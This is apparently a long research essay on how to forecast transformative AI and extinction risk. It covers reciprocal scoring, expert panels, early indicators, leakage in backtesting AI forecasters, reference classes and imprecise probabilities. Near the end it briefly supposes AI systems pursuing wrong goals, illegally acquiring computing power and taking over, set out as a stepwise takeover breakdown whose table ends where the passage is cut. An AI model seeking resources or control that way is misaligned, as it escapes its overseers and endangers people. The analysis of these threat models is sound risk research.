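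Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will. Bob and Charlie can then win only by modelling seriously too. Scott Alexander writes in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, it is natural for them to converge on the most accurate answer.

This argument assumes that careful research leads different people to the same answer, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The mathematical version also assumes that each person's research gives an unbiased estimate, so it doesn't cover cases where everyone shares a mistaken theory.

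Forecasters may also have a reason to ignore what only they know. If a forecaster has read an obscure article that the other team probably missed, using it could lower their pay. To reduce this risk, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each person has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance of missing it, compared with 28% for a team of 12.

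### Oil prices and Covid-19

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and Covid-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned the participants to compete for different prizes. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower is better.

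| Who won the prizes | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate forecasters | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Winners of a random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy when people gave their best guesses, and slightly less well when they gave full ranges. Under both methods, people forecast clearly better than those with no incentive to be accurate. But the questions resolved within four weeks, and participants could reasonably assume that superforecasters would get close to the right answers. That assumption is less safe for a question about 2100.

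The second test used questions that nobody can settle directly. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed various policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

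Later research supports parts of the ranking. The forecasters expected little from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of 114 areas in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

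The forecasts of deaths without new policies are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters gave wide ranges, and the 2020 figure was near the top quarter of what they thought likely. Still, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded someone for matching a median that was far too low.

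### Shared errors and published medians

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method's assumptions hold for existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to find. They add that forecasters could more easily guess what others will say by looking up what forecasters said last time.

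The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Its median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Anyone who now enters a similar contest can look up that number. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% might earn more by answering 0.5%. If many people do this, their forecasts will converge over time and look like a growing consensus, even if nobody has learned anything.

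There is some evidence that forecasters adjust their answers like this. Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 exercise, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference at only 15%, but they had no published median from an earlier round to copy.

Organisers could ask forecasters for both their private belief and a prediction of the other team's median, and pay only for the prediction. A gap between the two would show that people were adjusting their answers, but it wouldn't expose an error that both teams sincerely shared.

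### Letting a panel decide

Reciprocal scoring avoids a long wait. Other questions are hard to score because people may disagree about what happened. Forecasters can agree to let a later vote of experts decide, but the vote can't be held until the date in question.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used this approach in 2025. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked members what percentage of the panel would then say each one best matched reality. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

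Two readers objected that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The expected share of votes is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scores answers by squared error, so this expert should answer 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two vote shares. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to disagree. That expert would answer 23% despite giving rapid progress no chance.

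The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not fix the answers themselves, because some panellists had probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

A researcher at the institute defended the format, arguing that it allows scoring and stops a stubborn member's personal verdict from deciding the outcome. The researcher also said that the problem doesn't much affect the report's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence support each one. Both points are reasonable, but readers mostly want to know what the experts believe. The panel should also ask for that directly, as one critic suggested, even though it can't score the answer.

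### Early indicators

An early indicator is a question that resolves soon and whose answer should change a long-range forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make people reconsider the assumptions behind long timelines: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI, as Davidson defines it, by 2040. The indicator is whether AI will complete such software projects by the end of 2028. The forecaster thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2040, and a 40% chance if it isn't. These invented numbers imply four possibilities:

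| | AGI by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes the projects | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% | 52% |
| AI doesn't | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% | 48% |

If AI completes the projects, only the first row remains possible, and the chance of AGI by 2040 rises to 24/52, or 46%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 6/48, or about 13%. An indicator is useful if it might or might not happen and is much more likely in one future than in the other. If the forecaster had given the projects an 80% chance of completion in both futures, the result would leave the chance of AGI by 2040 at 30%.

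At the end of 2028, anyone can score the forecaster's 52%. But the outcome won't show whether 80% and 40% were the right numbers, and the size of the update depends on them. Checking them would require many cases in which AGI did or didn't follow. Someone who thinks coding ability has little to do with AGI can therefore accept the result and keep the same forecast.

Indicators can still help settle an argument between people who agree on what an indicator means. Suppose two forecasters both give an indicator an 80% chance of a positive result if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If one gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, they should put the overall chance of a positive result at 76% and 44%, respectively. A positive result would then favour the first forecaster, though only modestly.

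Using several indicators helps only if they are fairly independent. In the example, a positive result doubles the odds of AGI by 2040, so five independent positive results would raise the chance from 30% to 93%. But if five benchmarks all rose because of the same new model, they might justify little more than doubling the odds once.

Choosing good indicators is difficult. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". They suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge which questions are most informative. This brings back the problem of shared errors, because a group with the wrong theory of AI would agree on the wrong indicators. Karger and his coauthors also accept that their methods might improve only forecasts one to five years ahead, and argue that this would be valuable enough.

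### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

A long record on short-term questions may also fail to reveal how well someone judges very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G, who both always know the true probability of an event. F reports it, but G never gives a forecast below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, and they ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

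They estimate about a hundred million questions under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. The log score penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G disagree on only one question in 100. If the true probability on such a question is *p*, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)², which averages 0.01²/3. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is a hundredth of that, or about 0.0000003. The same steps give about 0.000025 for the log score.

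Luck affects scores far more than this. The number of questions needed is roughly:

1.645² × variance of the difference in scores / (F's average advantage)²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% requirement. The variance depends on whether F and G answer the same questions, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's example they don't. One may get easier questions or luckier outcomes, and it takes an enormous number of questions for this to average out. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the one question in 100 where they disagree, so luck affects the comparison much less.

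| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance, different questions | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| **Different questions needed** | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance, same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| **Same questions needed** | 110,000 | 80,000 |

The top half of the table matches Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the Brier score. Their figure for the log score is lower because they leave out constant factors. But forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, in which case roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule. About 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, but on average only five do, a difference just large enough to detect.

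Even 100,000 questions is far more than any person's record. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Someone who answered ten new questions every day would need 27 years to reach 100,000. A contest made up only of events with probabilities below 1% would need about 1,000 questions, which is feasible. But skill at forecasting freak weather and sporting upsets might not carry over to human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion still holds after the correction.

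### Testing AI forecasters on the past

An AI system could answer 100,000 questions in a few days. AI forecasters are also now close to the best people on short-term questions. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be chance. That is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 50.6% chance and a 50% chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points, or about 61% against 50%. But all the questions resolved within months.

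In principle, a model trained only on text written up to 2000 could forecast the following 25 years, and researchers could score its forecasts the same day. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget what happened. The method, called backtesting, works only if no later knowledge reaches the model.

Most models are trained on recent text, and developers' stated cut-off dates aren't reliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose official cut-off was October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, but a model's denial is clearly weak evidence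 that it lacks the information.

Web searches can also leak later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 forecasting questions with known answers, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search found an article from 2016, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

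These leaks can make a poor forecaster look excellent. On 93 questions, an AI model scored 0.24 with clean pages, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages that leaked strong clues or the answer, it scored 0.11. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so it may have misread some pages the same way when judging them and when forecasting. Its judgments about leaks mostly agreed with those of human judges, though.

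The problem grows with the forecast horizon. About 46% of the pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, because older pages have had more time to change. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against this with date filters, a second check by an AI model, and a ban on sites that report the answers. But even old data can contain later information if statisticians have since revised the figures.

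The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the reply. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. If a test scored in 2030 included the question "Will AGI arrive before 2040?", a model could infer that AGI had arrived by 2030. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions that would be settled by the test date whatever the outcome.

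Questions written afterwards have a subtler flaw, because the choice of question can give away the answer. One set asked whether someone would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand without already knowing about the body.

### Models that have read only old text

The cleanest solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) does this with writing from before 1913, and uses a test of 2,344 historical events to check whether information from after the cutoff leaked into the model. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Asking all of them about the same event in 2025 would show how accuracy changes as the horizon shortens from 12 years to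 one.

However, these models are much weaker than those that now rival top forecasters. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 4 billion, which come close to LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. If such a model forecasts badly, a stronger one might still do well. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the accuracy of its own dated models as a conservative lower bound.

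Even measuring leakage requires models like these. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked about economic growth. Models that couldn't have seen the answer in training scored up to 0.64 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, because some eras tend to have stronger growth than others. A modern model could therefore score 0.64 without having memorized any outcomes, though most of those tested had memorized which years had strong growth.

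Researchers can test strong models only on events that happened after training ended, which keeps the forecasting horizon short. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,568 events from a betting market with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that models can replay each event as the news comes in. All 12 models tested did worse than the market's prices at the time. Every event opened and closed within a single year.

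A large, leak-free model with a cut-off in 2000 would still forecast only one stretch of history, in which a few big events decided the answers to many questions. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster in 2023 could have picked a winner for the next American presidential election and based every political forecast on that guess, with an even chance of scoring very well. Over 25 years, a model could get lucky in the same way about the growth of the internet or the rise of China. And since AGI, as Davidson defines it, didn't arrive in any past period, a model could do well on every backtest without showing that it can predict when AGI will arrive.

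## Does transformative AI have any usable reference class?

A good record of forecasting past events helps someone forecast transformative AI only if those events resemble it in some relevant way. Critics with very different views of AI deny this resemblance. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no evidence for calculating the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is very high, argues that past rates are falsely reassuring because a new kind of mind would change the conditions that produced them. Others follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

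### No cases and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: count similar past cases, calculate from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

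A theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Forecasting AI requires predicting technology and governments, and no theory of either is comparable to the physics of impacts.

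That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from about zero to 1% among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

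Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion rests partly on the political principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a tipster giving odds on a horse, a government that restricts the release of AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose out.

This principle assigns the burden of proof, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. One reader imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have data on the danger, yet most people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it knew more. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They partly answer in a footnote that whoever wants to restrict freedom must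 justify the numbers. That rule is reasonable for most products, but people who might die in a catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk.

### Where does the line fall?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind". One way to measure the degree is to see how much an estimate moves when forecasters make different but defensible choices:

| Forecast | Range of estimates | Highest divided by lowest |
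|---|---|---|
| Budget for a £100 million British road, with a one-in-five chance of overspending | £137 million to £147 million | 1.07 |
| A driver's risk of a crash (Narayanan and Kapoor's illustration) | Varies by about 20% | 1.2 |
| AGI by 2036, as of 2020 (Davidson) | 1% to 18% | 18 |
| Extinction from AI by 2070 (Freitas-Groff) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 | About 1,700 |

No clear line separates questions that have a usable reference class from those that don't, but the date of AGI's arrival is far closer to having one than the risk of extinction is. The three classes that Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss were meant to predict AI's effects, and they don't discuss the record of ambitious research, the class that bears most directly on when AGI will arrive.

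Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, because a forecaster can build up a record on those. They object to forecasts of AGI because people can't agree on what it is. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant very little. A better definition would help with this problem, but forecasts of human extinction will always lack past cases. Their objection is therefore strong against a precise probability of extinction but much weaker against a rough range of dates for AGI.

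### Grexit and failed apocalypses

Tetlock argues that an event can look unique and still belong to broader classes. A Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have been the first by any country, but it would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which have happened before. Tetlock thinks even the collapse of the Soviet Union can be treated this way. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such events are far less unusual than extinction from AI.

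Superforecasters succeeded in the IARPA tournaments on questions about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. The organisers chose that range because very easy or very hard questions wouldn't have revealed differences in skill. Broad reference classes may work well in that range and badly for an event whose probability could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so the tournaments don't settle whether transformative AI has a usable reference class.

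Broader reference classes are easy to find, but most are open to the objection that someone chose them for the answer they give. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups fear of AI with fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has destroyed civilisation, though it grants that each prediction deserves to be judged on its own reasoning. The success rate in this class is zero, but it could not have been otherwise, because no one could have published the article if civilisation had been destroyed. Sceptics sometimes add older panics, such as the fear that railway travel caused madness, but those were fears of limited harm and are weak evidence of how often warnings of extinction are wrong.

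*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 message to a mailing list about future technology, objects to a similar class, events that somebody predicted would be unlike anything before. Whoever picks this class already has a good idea of what is in it. No list of such events exists, so they must also decide which ones count, and they will tend to remember those that fit their thesis. The writer asks why one shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N.

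A reference class is more trustworthy if somebody compiled it for another purpose. The Department for Transport's road records and Wikipedia's coverage of mathematical conjectures meet this test, but lists of failed apocalypses usually don't.

### A new kind of mind

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for students predicting when they will finish an essay. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) compares predicting a student's next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He thinks transformative AI comes from a different barrel. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposes testing whether a new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from one another. If it does, the outside view should work less well.

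He supports this with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship changed. Robert Lucas concluded that a statistical pattern can fail once the behaviour behind it changes, so forecasters should model the behaviour.

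Yudkowsky applies this to computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then programs running on those computers take over the engineering. After one doubling the programs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that 4.5. The total time is:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months, and the researchers improving them then start running on those computers. If the first doubling took 18 months and each later one took half as long as the last, computers would be infinitely fast after 36 months. Yudkowsky thinks a trend that depended on human brains should speed up once faster minds do the work, though he doesn't believe the literal result. How much it speeds up depends on how much of the work is thinking. If nine of the original 18 months went on building factories and waiting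 for machines, every doubling would still take at least nine months, so progress could at most double its pace.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's argument so far is that the old rate for resolving mathematical conjectures failed in 2026. But a forecaster who knows that a rate may fail still doesn't know what will replace it. Hanson replied that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories, and that people thinking about the distant future should rely on ideas that have worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He prefers weak, vague predictions based on causes, which are less likely to be wrong but hard to score.

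The same gap appears in arguments about extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three aren't neutral, because their company, Mechanize, is a target of people worried about AI. Their demand for evidence is still fair, since someone who rejects a comforting base rate has removed a reason to expect survival but still needs a reason to expect extinction.

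### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Popper claimed in 1957 to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

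The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument and calls attempts to foresee the effects of undiscovered knowledge "prophecy". If building AGI requires discoveries that nobody has made, its date seems unpredictable too.

The second step is true of the content of future discoveries, because anyone who could write out next year's proof today would already have it. But a forecaster can predict that a proof will appear without knowing how it goes. For decades, chip makers have similarly projected how many transistors would fit on a chip before anyone had invented the methods to put them there. Such projections can fail. Yudkowsky notes that one version of the trend, for single-processor speed, broke down in 2004, while the original version, for transistor density, continued.

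Popper was attacking people who thought history had inevitable stages, as many Marxists did. Mises Wire mentions a common defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. That defence works for someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040, whether or not it works for Marx. Popper's argument explains well why such a forecast can suddenly become outdated, since a new discovery may change how quickly others follow. It applies equally to people who are sure that AGI won't arrive this century, because they are also predicting the growth of knowledge.

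### Do one-off events have probabilities?

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends assigning probabilities to events that can't be repeated. People accept that an expert may call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely". But "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might act differently on each, so a percentage expresses the same kind of judgment more clearly.

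Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the forecaster knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a bent coin if you have no idea which way it is biased. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence behind it can ask.

He also says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. *Contra Scott Alexander on probability*, a podcast episode, calls this use of 50% "insane", and it can produce inconsistent probabilities. If someone equally ignorant considers whether AI, a virus or an asteroid will destroy the world first, the three can't each have a 50% chance, because only one can come first. Alexander doesn't rely on the 50%, because he thinks people know quite a lot. He starts from the reference class of technologies, most of which haven't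 destroyed the world. That suggests a low probability, which he adjusts by judgement because he thinks AI is more dangerous than most technologies.

In a related argument, a product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and that numbers make it easier to see how people's views change. In the example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another person puts the extinction risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. After such an attack happens, the first person raises the extinction risk to one in a thousand, while the second raises it only to 10.2%.

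The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction by this route alone, which is ten times the original estimate for all routes. To fit the other two numbers, the estimate after an attack should be at most one in 10,000. Stating probabilities is useful because it exposes mistakes like this one, which nobody could have found if the first person had only said "negligible".

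Consistent numbers can still be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object to governments acting on estimates with so little justification. Neither reply shows that forecasts of extinction are accurate enough for governments to act on.

### Does the number depend on the language?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that even a perfect reasoner couldn't settle on one probability of catastrophe from AI. It models the reasoner using Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. The reasoner writes every theory as a computer program, halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length, and then shifts weight towards the theories that predicted the evidence.

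The length of a program depends on the programming language. A theory in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals may be short in a language that has a word for this and long in one that doesn't. Any two languages have a translator of fixed length between them, which limits how much the theory's length can differ, and enough evidence normally outweighs the difference. The post argues that we will never have enough evidence about AI catastrophe to outweigh it.

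Suppose there are two groups of theories, dangerous ones that give a 90% chance of catastrophe and safe ones that give 1%. The dangerous theories are ten bits shorter in language A, and the safe ones are ten bits shorter in language B.

| Language | Weight of dangerous theories to safe ones | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 to 1 | 89.9% |
| B | 1 to 1,024 | 1.1% |

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) describes a view that sensible languages should differ by no more than a few dozen bits, the size of a few typed characters, in the complexity they assign to a theory. That difference is harmless when the evidence against a theory amounts to a thousand bits, but when there is no evidence, 30 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a billion.

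The arithmetic is correct, but the post assumes what it most needs to prove, that evidence can't separate the two groups. It says that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't help, but this is true only for theories that predict a thousand safe years. A theory with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year gives about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving that long, so it would lose nearly all its weight. Over ten years the same theory gives a 90% chance of survival, so the post's claim is roughly right for that period.

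According to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026), a Solomonoff reasoner that has seen enough sunrises becomes almost certain that the sun will always rise, whatever language it uses. But this guarantee can fail if each outcome follows some other, changing input. The probability that the pattern continues forever may then approach 0 or 1, depending on the inputs. AI is closer to this second case, because the danger depends on what developers build, and safe years with weak systems may reveal little about strong ones.

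In a comment on the post, a reader imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics to predict what would happen. The reader thought everyday facts about algorithms and economics could likewise inform estimates of AI risk. The post's author replied that people agree on the mechanism for meteors but not for an AI catastrophe, and that we can't use history to choose between two theories that both fit all of it. But people can compare the predictions made from each theory beforehand, for example about whether training would make AI systems honest. A theory that needs a new exception after every surprise also gets longer, so it loses weight whatever language it is written in.

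The post has a further argument, that the same news may push people in opposite directions. If an AI system finds many security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control and another that governments will now wake up and regulate it. The author treats the gap between them as a random walk and says that the time to reach agreement grows "superexponentially" as the share of divisive news approaches half. For steps of equal size, the standard result is less dramatic:

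pieces of news needed = gap / (step × (1 − 2 × divisive share))

If people start 20 bits apart and each piece of news changes the gap by one bit, they need 100 pieces on average to reach agreement when 40% are divisive, and 1,000 when 49% are. Agreement could still take far too long to be useful. But people can also check whether governments did regulate, which would settle part of the disagreement.

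Finally, the post points out that some definitions of catastrophe can't be tested. If doom means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that humanity will never recover. Vague definitions are a problem. Greaves surveys several conflicting ones in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Amodei giving a 25% chance that things go "really really badly", which could mean many things. But "AI kills everyone by 2100" has a deadline, so a finite stretch of history could settle it. A claim can also have a probability even if no finite test could settle it. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that it eventually lands only on heads is zero, though no number of tosses could confirm this.

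The post shows that if the evidence doesn't separate rival theories, a single number mostly reflects the choice of theory. It doesn't show that this will remain true of AI. The post itself proposes that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on what it would mean. This early indicator would be useless if evidence could never separate the theories.

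### Neither low nor high

People often treat missing evidence as support for the number they already favoured. People who favour a low number point out that humans have never gone extinct. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* mentions this base rate of zero but calls it "mild comfort". Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why published estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI is powerful are more likely to study it, and under some scoring rules the penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the estimates may be too low. Even if the published estimates are inflated, the true risk could be large or small.

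Arguments for a high number are no better. One reader of their essay reasoned that most possible arrangements of atoms contain no humans, so someone with no information should consider doom very likely. The same reasoning implies that humanity will probably be gone within a week. Others think that every imaginable catastrophe deserves at least 1%, but 101 mutually exclusive catastrophes would then have a combined probability above 100%. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* also rejects the idea that a past disaster implies at least a 1% chance of one many times larger.

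David Kinney, a philosopher of science, notes that without evidence a person is as free to choose a probability of zero as a positive one, and worries that always choosing a positive one would divert resources to ever less likely catastrophes. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who assign a small probability to a surprising claim without new evidence and then stress how much would be at stake. Defenders of the practice reply that refusing to give a number amounts to using zero. They are partly right, since a government that does nothing is treating the risk as too small to justify acting. But whether a risk is too small depends on what the action costs, so the same range of estimates can support one policy and not another.

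### Acting on a range

Imprecise probability is a formal way to express this kind of uncertainty. A forecaster states a set of probabilities instead of one, such as everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and updates each of them when evidence arrives. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if AI will cause extinction as it is if AI won't. The bottom of the range rises from 0.01% to 0.04%, and the top from 17% to 44%, so the range hardly narrows in relative terms. It would narrow if the forecasters who gave the extreme figures came to agree on a theory, or if evidence ruled out one of their theories.

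A wide range can still guide some decisions. Imagine a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and three measures that would each halve its probability. The figures are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Worth it if the risk is above | For risks from 0.01% to 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangerous incidents | $100 million | 0.002% | Always worth it |
| Independent tests of every large model | $10 billion | 0.2% | Depends on the risk |
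| A long pause in development | $1 trillion | 20% | Never worth it |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like the first, which make sense across the whole range of estimates. They add that such policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader sensibly asked that they also help if the risk is high. A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* argues for a similar approach, robust decision-making, and says that officials mainly want to know what would halve a risk, whatever its level. That is enough to decide on cheap measures, but decisions about expensive ones also depend on the level of risk. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the pause becomes worthwhile at a risk of 2%, which is within the range of estimates. People also disagree about whether a pause would reduce the risk at all.

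Followers of Popper would do without probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani (2020) suggests proposing actions, criticising them and choosing the one that best survives. This is a good way to find flaws in a plan, but it is less helpful when two plans survive and the choice between them depends on how likely a danger is.

Yudkowsky favours causal models, but they need reference classes more than he implies. The asteroid estimate is a causal model of something nobody has seen, but its parts come from records of small impacts and nuclear tests. Even if transformative AI as a whole resembles nothing before it, a model of it can similarly use records of how fast computing power has grown, how long power stations take to build, how long clinical trials last and how quickly firms adopted earlier software.

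The trouble is that some parts have no record. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay broke down an AI takeover into five steps:

| Step | Reader's estimate | A more worried estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People build AGI this century | 95% | 95% |
| They build powerful agents before making them safe is easy | 65% | 80% |
| Efforts to give these agents safe goals fail | 20% | 40% |
| The agents are able to take over | 50% | 70% |
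| No safe AI stops them | 15% | 40% |
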